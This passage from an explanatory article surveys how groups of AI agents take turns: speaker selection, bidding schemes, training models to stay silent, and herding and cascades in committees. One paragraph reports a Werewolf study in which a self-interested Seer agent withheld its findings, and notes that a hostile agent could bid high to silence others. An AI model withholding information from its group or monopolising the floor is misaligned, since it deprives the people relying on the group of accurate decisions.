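The comparison probably underestimates what people can do. The twelve viewers weren't native speakers of English, and they watched from a fixed camera angle instead of taking part. The model received a written record of the preceding talk with each question, while the viewers had to rely on memory. The viewers also agreed only moderately about who would speak next, so part of the difficulty lies in the task itself. Still, the model did much better than GPT-4o did when Inoue and colleagues tested it on three-person conversations in Japanese. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the newer models, the language, the kind of conversation or the longer context.

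### Is a good prediction a good choice?

These tests count a prediction as correct if it matches who actually spoke next, even if that person repeated an earlier point or talked over someone with better information. A model that predicts human turns well has therefore learned something about how people take turns, but not necessarily about who should speak.

In the AMI meetings, people found the next speaker somewhat easier to predict when a few participants did most of the talking. The reasoning that Fukuda and colleagues print from Qwen3-14B uses the same kind of pattern, favouring a participant who "has been leading the meeting" over one who hasn't said much lately. This is a sensible way to predict who will speak next, but using it to choose speakers would keep giving turns to agents that had already had plenty. In the payroll example, it could pass over the ledger agent, just as a model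 selector could.

When someone asks a named person a question, predicting who will speak next is closer to choosing who should. The person everyone expects to speak often has the answer, and the murder mystery gives some support for letting that person go next. Prediction is also useful when agents join a meeting with people, because an agent that expects a person to speak can wait. For a group made up only of agents, a more direct test would let the predictor choose each speaker on questions with known answers, and compare the results with a round-robin that uses the same number of model calls.

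## What happens when agents decide for themselves when to speak?

A selector or predictor has to judge from the outside which agent has something to add. Under self-selection, the agents judge this for themselves, usually by bidding for the next turn. In the payroll example, this could avoid the selector's main weakness, because the ledger agent can see the entry about George and the selector can't. But it helps only if the ledger agent bids high at the right moment.

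### How bidding works

Several bidding systems come from research on Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, built a version for eight language-model players. Two are werewolves, who know each other and try to kill a player each night. Each day, all the surviving players debate and vote on whom to throw out. One of the six players who aren't werewolves, the Seer, secretly learns a player's role every night. A debate lasts eight turns, and before each turn every player chooses a bid:

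- 0: it would rather listen.
- 1: it has some general thoughts.
- 2: it has an important, specific point.
- 3: it urgently needs to speak next.
- 4: someone has addressed it directly, so it has to reply.

The highest bidder speaks. In a tie, the program draws a winner at random, with better odds for any player that the last speaker mentioned.

Bids from 0 to 3 measure how much a player has to contribute, but a 4 means the player is obliged to respond, much as people are when asked a question in conversation. A player with nothing to say can therefore outbid one with urgent news. Players bid 4 about 40% of the time when the last speaker had mentioned them. When a Seer exposed a werewolf called Ginger, Ginger and her fellow werewolf Jackson bid 4 to defend her, while the other players bid 0 or 2.

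This system doesn't penalize high bids, so a player can bid high every time. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) widened the scale to 0–10 and reduced the later influence of players that often overbid. This discourages empty talk, but it could also penalize an agent that has a lot to contribute.

The group chat in Swarms, an open-source toolkit, applies bidding to ordinary work. In a single call, each agent privately returns a score from 0 to 1 and the message it would post. The program then adjusts the scores:

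*adjusted score*ᵢ = *score*ᵢ − *penalty* × *recent*ᵢ

where *recent*ᵢ is 1 if agent *i* spoke recently (by default, in the last turn) and 0 if it didn't. The highest adjusted score wins, provided that it is above a threshold. If no score is, the chat ends. Every agent writes a full message each turn and the program discards all but one, so twelve calls among four agents produce only three messages. An agent that crashes gets a score of 0 and looks just like one with nothing to add.

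*Treadstone* (2026) describes a data analysis platform that gives each role its own threshold for speaking. The agents score themselves, and the highest scorer replies first. The others then score themselves again, and each can speak once. A request for a column's average gets one answer, while a broader question may get several.

In *Think-Before-Speak*, each agent that wants to speak estimates how many seconds it would need to think, and the one with the shortest estimate speaks next. The estimate is a number that the model writes, not a measured time. The rule could favour an agent that already has an opinion over one that has to check dozens of ledger entries.

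*Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) presents a Werewolf agent that decides when to speak using its own thresholds, with no central comparison of bids. The agent writes several private thoughts and rates how worthwhile each would be to express, from 1 to 5. If someone has addressed it, it always replies. If anyone may speak, it needs a thought rated at least 4.0. If another player is due to answer, the threshold rises to 4.3 because the agent would be interrupting. When no thought reaches the threshold, it sometimes posts a quick reaction anyway to avoid long silences. Players in Werewolf Arena, by contrast, bid before they have anything specific to post.

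### One round of bids

Suppose the payroll agent has just written that wages are $3,000 and no tax is due, and has asked the law agent to confirm. The ledger agent has noticed the payment to George. The table shows invented bids on the scales used by Bailis and colleagues and by Swarms. The threshold of 0.6 and the penalty of 0.3 come from Swarms' example.

| Agent | Bid from 0 to 4 | Score from 0 to 1 | Score after the penalty |
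|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Payroll | 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Ledger | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the 0–4 scale, the law agent speaks because a direct question ranks above urgency. It has only the $6,000 threshold and the payroll figure, so it will probably confirm the mistake. The ledger agent then has to bid again.

Under Swarms' rule, the ledger agent speaks. Without the penalty, the payroll agent would have spoken again with its score of 0.85. But the outcome depends on how the law agent scores itself. Swarms' instructions list being addressed as a strong reason to respond, and any score above 0.80 would have given the law agent the turn under this rule too.

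The next turn can go wrong in a different way. The ledger agent has now posted George's payment and scores itself 0.85, because it still has to add up the wages. The payroll agent scores 0.60 and the law agent 0.50. The penalty lowers the ledger agent's score to 0.55, which leaves no score above the 0.60 threshold, so the chat ends before any agent has added up the wages. An agent needs a score above 0.9 to speak twice in a row. A penalty meant to give other agents a turn can therefore end a discussion when only one agent has more to contribute.

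The threshold also affects how long a discussion lasts. If every turn has the same probability *q* of producing a speaker, and the chat allows *m* agent messages, the expected number of messages is

*q* + *q*² + … + *q*ᵐ

With a limit of 11 messages, this comes to 8.2 when *q* is 0.95 and 3.7 when *q* is 0.8. Swarms notes that real turns depend on one another, but the formula shows how a slightly higher threshold could end a discussion early.

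### Why silence is hard to train

Bidding relies on agents holding back when they have nothing to add, but most training teaches a model to give the best response it can to whatever it receives. *When2Speak* tries to teach restraint with about 216,000 examples from 16,000 artificial conversations between two to six people and an AI assistant. In each example, the model gets up to eight recent messages and must decide whether to speak. Silence is correct in 87% of the test examples. Only 14% of the assistant's turns follow a direct request by name, so the model usually has to infer from context that it should speak.

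Because of this imbalance, a model that never speaks is right 87% of the time. *When2Speak* therefore reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for staying silent. A model that never speaks scores about 0.47 out of 1 on this measure.

The imbalance soon made the model stay silent every time during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices. A random batch contained about 28 examples where silence was correct and 4 where speaking was. The model tried each decision eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average. Once all eight attempts were silent, they got the same score, so training no longer pushed the model to speak, even where it should. Filling half of each batch with speaking examples prevented this. Two small models, with one and three billion parameters, also fell permanently silent during supervised fine-tuning,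 an earlier stage of training in which a model learns from correct answers.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, at each stage. The last two columns apply its error rates to 100 moments, of which 13 call for a message.

| Stage | Macro F1 | Missed chances to speak | False interruptions | Wanted messages | Unwanted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.337 | 12.8% | 73.1% | 11 | 64 |
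| After fine-tuning | 0.740 | 52.1% | 4.4% | 6 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.673 | 18.6% | 22.7% | 11 | 20 |

Fine-tuning made the model so cautious that it missed half of its chances to speak. Reinforcement learning recovered most of them, but about two-thirds of the model's messages were then unwanted. Its overall accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, lower than it would have scored by never speaking. This may be partly because the training batches were balanced, which prepared the model for conversations in which half the moments call for a message. *When2Speak* suggests adjusting the threshold for speaking after training.

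In these figures, a model's decision to speak counts as correct if the assistant spoke at that point in the scripted conversation. GPT-4-turbo wrote the scripts under instructions to have the assistant appear one to three times. The test doesn't measure whether the message would have helped anyone.

Models that receive only a prompt can also err in opposite directions. Qwen3-4B spoke in 90% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, while the larger Qwen3-8B never spoke. A designer who changes the model behind a group of bidding agents may therefore need to set the threshold again.

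### What people do with an open floor

When people choose for themselves when to talk, a few usually do most of the talking. Bales, Strodtbeck and colleagues (1951), in *Channels of Communication in Small Groups*, found that the most active member of a six-person group made over 40% of the contributions. Stephan and Mishler (1952), in *The Distribution of Participation in Small Groups*, described the pattern with a simple formula:

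*share*ₖ = *share*₁ × *r*ᵏ⁻¹

where *k* is a member's rank by amount of talk and *r* is a constant below 1. If *r* is 0.6, the members of a six-person group make 42%, 25%, 15%, 9%, 5% and 3% of the contributions.

Models also differ in how much they talk. In ten games between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's pair of werewolves took an average of 3.13 of the eight turns in each debate, while Gemini's took 1.75. The extra turns didn't seem to help, and Bailis and colleagues think they gave Gemini's villagers more chances to spot the GPT-4 werewolves. Both models are old and ten games is a small sample, but in a group that mixes models, one model could get more turns simply because it bids higher.

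Waiting to speak can also reduce how many ideas people produce. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, investigated why people who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. In one experiment, they put people in separate rooms and used lights to show when someone else was talking. People who had to wait their turn produced about half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time, even when they couldn't hear the others. Diehl and Stroebe called this effect production blocking. While people wait, they may forget an idea, decide against it or stop thinking of new ones.

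A bidding system can lose an idea even though agents can reread the transcript at their next turn. Swarms discards the messages that don't win and then prompts every agent to respond to the latest one, so a point in a discarded message may not come up again once the discussion has moved on. Tanaka and colleagues built an agent that stores its unspoken thoughts and retrieves those that relate to a new message.

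The best-known evidence for sharing speaking turns evenly comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five, and found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This general ability tended to be lower in groups where a few people dominated the conversation, and its correlation with the variance in speaking turns was −0.41.

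Later findings on this are mixed. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general group ability, and how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed earlier data and doubted that such an ability exists. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found no support for a link with turn-taking. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

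Even if the link is real, people in capable groups may take roughly equal turns because they already listen to one another, and forcing equal turns on a weaker group might not improve it. Equal turns also make less sense when agents hold different documents. If the answer is in the ledger, the agent holding it should probably speak more than the others.

### Does a high bid mean that an agent has something useful to say?

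A bid is informative only if agents tend to bid higher when they have something useful to say. Suppose one of *n* agents holds a fact that the group is missing. A random draw gives that agent the next turn with probability 1/*n*. Bidding improves on this only if the agent outbids the others more than 1/*n* of the time, and does worse if the agent tends to hold back.

In the simulated town hall meetings of *Think-Before-Speak*, agents with different views discussed a rule requiring solar panels and rated their own reactions on scales from 0 to 1. When agents chose for themselves when to speak, a 0.1 rise in an agent's sense of conflict with the discussion roughly doubled the odds that it wanted to speak. This is encouraging because an agent that reads "no tax is due" while looking at George's payment should notice a conflict.

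But a rise of 0.1 in perceived pressure to keep quiet, such as a risk of being isolated, roughly halved the odds that an agent wanted to speak. A lone agent with the right answer could face both effects. The agents were told to report these reactions, so agents in a working group might not show the same pattern. Once an agent wanted to speak, neither reaction had a clear effect on whether it got to speak. Under self-selection, that depended on the estimates of thinking time, which may have little to do with who has the best point.

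Agents can also fail to recognize that they have something to add. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as stand-ins for absent members of the AMI design meetings. Each agent had a briefing on the person it represented, and the recordings showed when that person had made a point. Agents with only a prompt stayed silent at 51.4% of those moments. They responded to their names but missed openings that were less direct, and they held back points because the general topic had already come up.

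Khan and colleagues then built a system that keeps a running record of open questions, decisions and what each person has said. It stayed silent at only 2.5% of the moments. The share of points it raised successfully doubled from 26% to 52%, so knowing when to speak solved only about half of the problem. A longer stretch of transcript without the record didn't achieve the same result.

Other agents speak too soon. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) used a guessing game in which one agent describes a secret thing and another can cut in at any point. Its results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters include a useful comparison with random timing:

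| When the guesser cuts in | Games won | Average length in tokens (pieces of text) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.3% | 346 |
| At random | 71.0% | 360 |
| When the prompted model chooses | 50.0% | 461 |
| When the trained model chooses | 74.3% | 262 |

When prompted to decide when to interrupt, the model did much worse than random timing, and its premature guesses made the games longer. To train it, the researchers played out conversations from many possible interruption points and labelled an interruption as good if it reduced the amount of text without hurting the result. Training restored the success rate and shortened the games. In a debate task, the prompted model's interruptions didn't reduce accuracy, so the harm depends on the task. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may choose better moments to interrupt.

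An agent may also know something useful and have a reason to keep it to itself. A Seer who reveals a werewolf helps the village but becomes a target that night. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, kept Werewolf Arena's bidding and changed one player's goal from winning as a team to surviving. When that player was the Seer, the share of its messages that revealed its role or its findings fell from 53% to 37%. The players in a Werewolf game have opposing interests, so this evidence says less about agents that share a goal, such as the three payroll agents. But it does show why a designer can't assume that the best-informed agent will use the floor to share what it knows. (A hostile agent could also bid high simply to keep others from speaking.)

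How readily people speak up isn't a reliable sign of their competence either. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?*, found that people with dominant personalities seemed more competent than they were, partly because they spoke up more readily.

Self-selection still has one clear advantage over a fixed order, in that an agent can respond to an error right away. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) proposes urgency-based turns because a false premise can spread while other agents wait for a speaker to finish. Overall, the evidence for bidding is stronger when training or a record of the discussion helps agents judge when to speak. It gives little reason to trust the bids of a model that has only a prompt.

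No published experiment appears to have varied only the bidding rule and measured how often a group of agents reached the right answer. An experiment could collect bids in every discussion but, in half of them, shuffle the bids among the agents before choosing a speaker. The agents, instructions and number of messages would stay the same, so any difference in accuracy would come from the link between a bid and the agent that made it.

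The existing comparisons don't show how letting agents choose when to speak affects what a group decides. Nonomura and Mori staged a murder mystery but didn't measure whether the agents identified the murderer. Park and colleagues compare five structures, none of which lets agents choose when to speak. *Time to Talk* (2025) put an agent into live games with people and measured whether it seemed human; 59.6% of the players recognized that it wasn't.

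Tanaka and colleagues compared their agent, which rated its thoughts, with a simpler one that had a 30% chance of speaking whenever the floor was open. Ten people each watched six games. Four preferred the simpler agent, three preferred the more complex one, and three had no preference. The more complex agent took five model calls to respond instead of two, and viewers complained that it left questions unanswered. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the two agents also chose their words differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

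In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a round-robin for their own version of Werewolf, with a different player starting each day, so that everyone could take part equally. They tested four sets of rules over 500 games each, and the villagers won between 57% and 73% of games, depending on the set. However, they changed the speaking order together with the rules for tied votes or the powers of the Doctor, who protects a player each night, and none of the four sets let players bid to speak.

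## Who should speak first in a committee?

Fairness is one reason to rotate the first speaker. Speaking order can also affect whether a group gets the right answer, because people who speak later may repeat what they have heard instead of adding what they know. Economists call this herding, and their models show which speaking orders make it worse.

### How a herd forms

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable. Suppose that 99 tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels out their own tip for B, so they fall back on the 51% and also choose A. They would have chosen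 A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Each person in this example makes the best choice they can from what they know, and nobody is careless or trying to fit in. But by choosing this way, the second person withholds a tip that would have helped everyone behind them. Banerjee points out that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

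Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often a herd goes wrong. In their basic model, two options start out equally likely to be right, and each person has private evidence that is correct with probability *p*. The first person follows their own evidence. The second does the same if it agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the first two make the same choice, the third should copy them whatever their own evidence suggests, and so should everyone after that. This is an informational cascade. In a long line of people, the probability of a wrong one is

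(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

When people decide in turn and each person's private evidence has a 70% chance of being right, there is a 25% chance that they fall into a cascade on the wrong answer, in which everyone follows the earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Adding more people doesn't help, because the cascade almost always starts early. The chance that none has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. If the same people voted by secret ballot, the majority would become almost certain to be right as the group grew, as Condorcet showed in 1785.

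Cascades like this depend on people seeing only one another's choices. If they could also see one another's evidence, someone who copied the crowd would still add to what everyone knew, and enough contrary evidence would eventually change the crowd's choice. A small piece of public information can also break a cascade, because the cascade rests on the evidence of the first few people, however many have joined.

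Order starts to matter when some people are better informed than others. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows, even if that person has only a slight edge. Suppose the first person is right 71% of the time and all the others 70%. The second person defers to the first, as does everyone after, so a committee of any size is right 71% of the time. If the first person were right only 69% of the time, the second would follow their own evidence, and later members would have more information to use. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for people to decide in order from least to most accurate, since a better-informed person late in the order can break a mistaken cascade.

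### Experts who want to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, asked which speaking order works best when experts advise a decision maker. In the courtroom version of their model, the defendant is either guilty or innocent, and each expert speaks once in front of everyone. Each expert has private evidence of guilt or innocence, which is right with probability *r*. Everybody knows each expert's accuracy, *r*, but the experts can't prove what their evidence is. They care only about looking well informed once the truth comes out, not about the verdict.

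Let *q* be the shared belief that the defendant is guilty, based on everything said so far. An expert's statement is informative only while

1 − *r* ≤ *q* ≤ *r*

Suppose that *q* is 0.8 and the next expert's accuracy is two-thirds. If the expert's evidence points to innocence, the chance of guilt falls only from 0.8 to two-thirds. The evidence is still probably wrong, and reporting it would probably make the expert look bad later, so the expert says "guilty" whatever the evidence. The listeners know this, so they learn nothing from what the expert says.

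The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of guilt are *q*/(1 − *q*), and an expert's strength is *r*/(1 − *r*). An informative report of guilt multiplies the odds by the expert's strength, and a report of innocence divides them by it. An expert whose strength is below the odds in favour of the leading verdict will herd.

Junior-first order, which economists call "anti-seniority", has the least accurate expert speak first and the most accurate last. It seems better because it can bring out more evidence. When two experts start from even odds, the group hears both experts' evidence if the weaker one speaks first, but only the stronger one's if the stronger one does. With only two experts, this doesn't change the verdict, because the weaker one's evidence couldn't outweigh the stronger one's. In larger groups it can, because several weak opinions can outweigh a strong one.

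### Four experts and one verdict

Ottaviani and Sørensen use an example with four experts to show how junior-first order can fail. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, so the odds of guilt are 1.

| Expert | Accuracy | Strength | Evidence points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 (62.5%) | 5/3 | Guilt |
| B | 9/14 (64.3%) | 9/5 | Guilt |
| C | 25/34 (73.5%) | 25/9 | Guilt |
| D | 5/6 (83.3%) | 5 | Innocence |

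Someone who could see all the evidence would multiply the first three strengths and divide by the fourth. The result is 5/3, so the right decision on this evidence is to convict. The next table shows how the odds change under junior-first order and under an order that swaps the last two speakers.

| Turn | Order A, B, C, D | Odds of guilt | Order A, B, D, C | Odds of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
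| 1 | A says guilty | 5/3 | A says guilty | 5/3 |
| 2 | B says guilty | 3 | B says guilty | 3 |
| 3 | C says guilty, but would have said so anyway | 3 | D says innocent | 3/5 |
| 4 | D says innocent | 3/5 | C says guilty | 5/3 |
| Verdict | Acquit | | Convict | |

In junior-first order, A and B raise the odds of guilt to 3. C's strength is about 2.8, too low to go against them, so C's "guilty" carries no information. D is strong enough to speak honestly and lowers the odds to 3/5. The decision maker acquits, although A, B and C had evidence of guilt that together outweighed D's.

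In the other order, D speaks when the odds are 3 and lowers them to 3/5. That is close enough to even for C's evidence to matter, so C reports it and the odds rise to 5/3.

The junior-first committee does no better than D alone. A, B and C can never build up odds strong enough to outweigh D's evidence, so the verdict always matches that evidence and is right 83.3% of the time. Senior-first order gives the same result because the other three follow D. With the order A, B, D, C, the verdict is right 85.3% of the time. The gain is small because A, B and C all disagree with D in only about 8% of cases, and even then they are right only 62.5% of the time.

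### Why no order always works

Four experts always have at least one speaking order that leads to the decision that all the evidence supports. Which order works depends on their accuracies, so a chair can't use one rule for every group. For example, keeping junior-first order but moving anyone who might herd to the end works for the four experts above but fails for some other committees.

With five or more experts, there may be no speaking order that does as well as letting the decision maker see everyone's evidence. Suppose five experts have slightly different accuracies, all of about 70%, so that any two of them together outweigh any one of the others. If the first two agree, the other three follow them, even if all three have evidence that the first two are wrong. The best order gives the right answer about 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% if the decision maker could see all the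 evidence. Choosing each speaker based on what earlier speakers have said doesn't solve this. Groups of equally able members are therefore especially prone to herding.

Making a member better informed can also make a committee worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove this with five experts, A to E, whose strengths are close to 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a logarithmic scale, where strengths add. The experts speak in the order D, E, B, C, A. If D and E disagree and B sides with E, their side leads by 7 + 4 − 6, or about 5. This is just under C's strength, so C can still speak honestly. If B becomes slightly better informed, the lead rises just above C's strength. C then herds with B and E, and so does A, even if both have evidence for D's side that would have reversed the verdict. If A also improves slightly, no change of order makes up for the loss, so at least one of the two improvements must have made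 the committee worse.

The number of experts also matters, because for a given combined strength the model favours a single expert. Two experts who are each right two-thirds of the time have a combined strength of 2 × 2 = 4, the same as one expert who is right 80% of the time. But the pair are right only two-thirds of the time, because they often disagree and leave the decision maker with even odds.

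### Reporting all at once

Having the experts report at the same time can remove the need to find the right order. When the odds start out even, *q* is one half, which lies within every expert's informative range, so everyone reports honestly and the decision maker can weigh all the evidence. The committee of four would then be right 85.3% of the time.

Simultaneous reports can hide evidence if the group starts with a strong opinion. Suppose everyone initially thinks the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty, and the two experts have accuracies of 65% and 75%. The weaker expert's report depends on their evidence only when the chance of guilt is between 35% and 65%, so in simultaneous reports they say "guilty" whatever they have seen. If the stronger expert speaks first and reports innocence, the chance of guilt falls to about 44%. The weaker expert then reveals their evidence, in the one case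 where it could change the verdict. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that a group with a strong initial opinion might have a few people speak openly, then switch to simultaneous reports once opinion is more evenly balanced.

Speaking in turn can also help when experts know how good they are. Someone who contradicts the previous speaker is then more likely to have strong evidence, and the decision maker can take this into account. But the advantage depends on how the experts' abilities are related. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studied two speakers who compete to convince a judge, where each is less likely to be an expert if the other is one. In part of the range it examined, the judge did worse with honest reports made openly in sequence than with honest reports made simultaneously.

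### Orders for a majority vote

The best order also depends on who makes the final decision. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the decision maker can give more weight to a better expert, but a majority vote counts everyone equally. Alpern and Chen (2020), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, studied jurors who hear the earlier votes and then vote for whichever verdict they think more likely. They proved that with three jurors, the juror of middle ability should vote first, the most able second and the least able last.

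When the ablest of three jurors votes second, one independent vote has already come in and the outcome is still open. If the ablest votes first, the others may copy that vote, and if the ablest votes last, the first two may already have settled the verdict. Simulations support a similar pattern for juries of five and seven, in which the juror of middle ability votes first, followed by the abler jurors in ascending order and then the weaker jurors in descending order.

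In this model, senior-first order is more reliable than junior-first, unless all the jurors are equally able. Alpern and Chen also found that a secret ballot works better than open voting in the best order when jurors have similar abilities, but worse when their abilities differ a lot. They quote Dekel and Piccione's earlier finding that, under certain conditions, better-informed people should vote earlier if everyone cares about the group's decision instead of their own reputation. A developer who borrows an order from this literature therefore needs to know whether the final decision maker counts the agents' answers or weighs them.

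### Courts, parliaments and experiments

Concern about speaking order is old. In capital cases, the Talmud, the main text of Jewish law, requires the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, to begin with the judges on the side benches, where the junior judges sat.

The US Supreme Court has used both senior-first and junior-first orders. According to a 1992 reference work that Ottaviani and Sørensen quote, the chief justice opened the discussion of a case, and the others gave their views in descending order of seniority. The justices used to vote in ascending order afterwards, largely to protect junior members from pressure. By 1992, they usually revealed how they would vote when they first spoke, so most cases didn't need a separate vote. Voting junior-first may not have done much to prevent herding, since the junior justices had already heard their senior colleagues' views.

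A committee can also order speakers by the side they take instead of by ability. In the British House of Commons, the Speaker tries to call members from alternate sides. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model gives one reason to do this. When opinion leans heavily towards guilt, a neutral expert will go along with it, but someone with a moderate bias towards acquittal may still report evidence of innocence. A fanatic's argument would carry no information, because a fanatic would argue for acquittal whatever the evidence. In *Group Decision Making with Balanced Procedures*, Boyer-Kassem and Imbert simulated a similar rule that calls voters in an order that keeps the running count balanced. The effects of conformity disappeared in a single round of voting. Under such a rule, whoever calls on people has some influence over the result, beyond any power over motions and votes.

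*Signal Qualities, Order of Decisions, and Informational Cascades* (Sasaki, 2005) directly compared junior-first and senior-first order. In the experiment, 66 students worked in groups of six. In each round, the experimenter drew one of two states, A or B, and each student then drew a marble from a box whose mix of colours depended on the state. The marble's colour was a clue to the state, and the clues ranged in accuracy from 55% to 80%. The students guessed the state one after another, knowing the earlier guesses and how accurate each person's clue was, and earned 200 yen for each correct guess.

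| Result | Junior-first | Senior-first |
|---|---|---|
| Individual guesses that were correct | 69.5% | 81.9% |
| Rounds in which every guess matched the student's own clue | 58.0% | 20.0% |
| Rounds in which someone ignored their clue and all six were right | 14.3% | 60.0% |
| Rounds in which someone ignored their clue and all six were wrong | 1.8% | 10.0% |

The first row averages individual guesses and doesn't measure a group decision, so senior-first order's large lead there doesn't show that it leads to better group decisions. In senior-first order, the student with the best clue guesses first and the others can copy, so the average should be close to 80%. In junior-first order, the early students have only weak clues, which lowers the average. If all six had ignored one another, they would have been right 67.5% of the time on average.

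A committee wants the best single answer it can get from everyone's information. Someone who saw all six clues would be right about 85.5% of the time. Junior-first order revealed far more of the clues, so a decision maker who weighted the guesses by accuracy might have come closer to that figure, though Sasaki didn't test this.

The students also herded less than the theory predicts. In senior-first order, the second student should always copy the first, but in 15% of rounds they followed their own clue instead. The two students' clues should conflict in about 35% of rounds, so the second student seems to have followed their own clue in roughly two out of five conflicts. Doing this makes individual guesses worse but gives later speakers more information.

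Other experiments suggest that people take into account the order in which others speak. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people in mock juries voted differently when they took turns than when they voted at the same time, and that later voters used what earlier votes revealed. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) found that people who listen to a series of witnesses can recognize a possible cascade from the speaking order and the witnesses' social status. A final decision maker is in a similar position to those listeners, and should give less weight to agreement if the most senior person spoke first.

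Going first can also protect a speaker from other people's mistakes. Hewitt, Kane and Garry (2013) combined data from five experiments in which people discussed something they had seen. Those who spoke first were less often misled into reporting things they hadn't seen.

### Which assumptions do AI agents break?

Ottaviani and Sørensen's results depend on the assumptions that experts care about their reputations, have independent evidence, know one another's accuracy and can't prove what they know. Each of these assumptions can fail in groups of AI agents.

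In the model, an expert who cared only about personally giving the likelier answer would behave exactly like one protecting a career, so the model may still apply to AI agents, which have no careers to protect. An expert who cared only about the group's decision, and wanted what the decision maker wanted, would always report honestly. Telling each agent to report its own evidence even when it disagrees might make it behave more like this second expert, if it follows the instruction.

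The assumption of independent evidence is harder to satisfy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a test of 71 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Agents that run on the same model, as in most debate designs, may make the same mistakes even more often.

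Suppose experts A and B are copies of one model and have read the same document. B's agreement with A then adds little or nothing, so the odds should stay near 5/3 instead of rising to 3. C's strength is about 2.8, so C should speak honestly. But if C counts A and B as two independent opinions, it will herd when it shouldn't. Simultaneous reports don't solve this. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-trading signals from several models, the models agreed without any communication.

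Agents also may not know how accurate the others are. A model's average benchmark score is weak evidence of whether it can read a particular ledger, and a role such as "senior analyst" doesn't make an agent more accurate. Without a reliable ranking, a developer can't set up a junior-first or senior-first order.

The assumption that no one can prove their evidence is often false, which helps the group. In the payroll example, the ledger agent can paste the entry for George's payment into the transcript, where the others can check it. This resembles the case in which people see the evidence behind each choice and a mistaken consensus can still reverse. Asking agents to post their evidence before their conclusions may therefore prevent more herding than changing the speaking order. Alpern and Chen found that when three jurors reveal their evidence along with their votes, senior-first order is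 best.

The models also assume that people weigh others' choices correctly, but AI agents may not. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment on music charts. Agents took turns, and each chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some saw how many recommendations each song already had. Others chose independently, which gave a baseline for how appealing the songs were.

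All 13 models herded. When the counts were visible but the songs were in random order, the agents' recommendations strayed from the baseline about nine times as far as people's downloads had in the original experiment. When the list put the most popular songs first, they strayed about four times as far. In that condition, for every model, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its baseline appeal did. Models that reason before they answer herded much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

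The comparison with people is rough, since the agents only read lyrics and the people listened to a different set of songs. Judging songs also has no right answer, and the agents saw only popularity counts, not reasons. The experiment therefore shows how strongly agents respond to popularity, but not how often a committee that exchanges evidence would go wrong.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models herd less. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, but *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) found that larger models herded more. In its groups of large models deciding on applications, agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The paper concludes that later agents adopt the first agent's decision unchanged. However, agreement alone doesn't prove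 this, because similar models might have reached the same decision independently.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared agents that debated with agents that reflected on their own answers. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. This result doesn't isolate the effect of speaking order, but *When Order Matters* (2026) found that the first speaker had an advantage in AI debates.

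A developer who can't rank the agents can still use Banerjee's remedy of hiding the first few choices. In a human meeting, this means sending people out of the room or collecting written opinions. With AI agents, the program only has to leave earlier messages out of each agent's input until that agent has posted its own evidence.

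## Does speaking first give an AI agent more influence?

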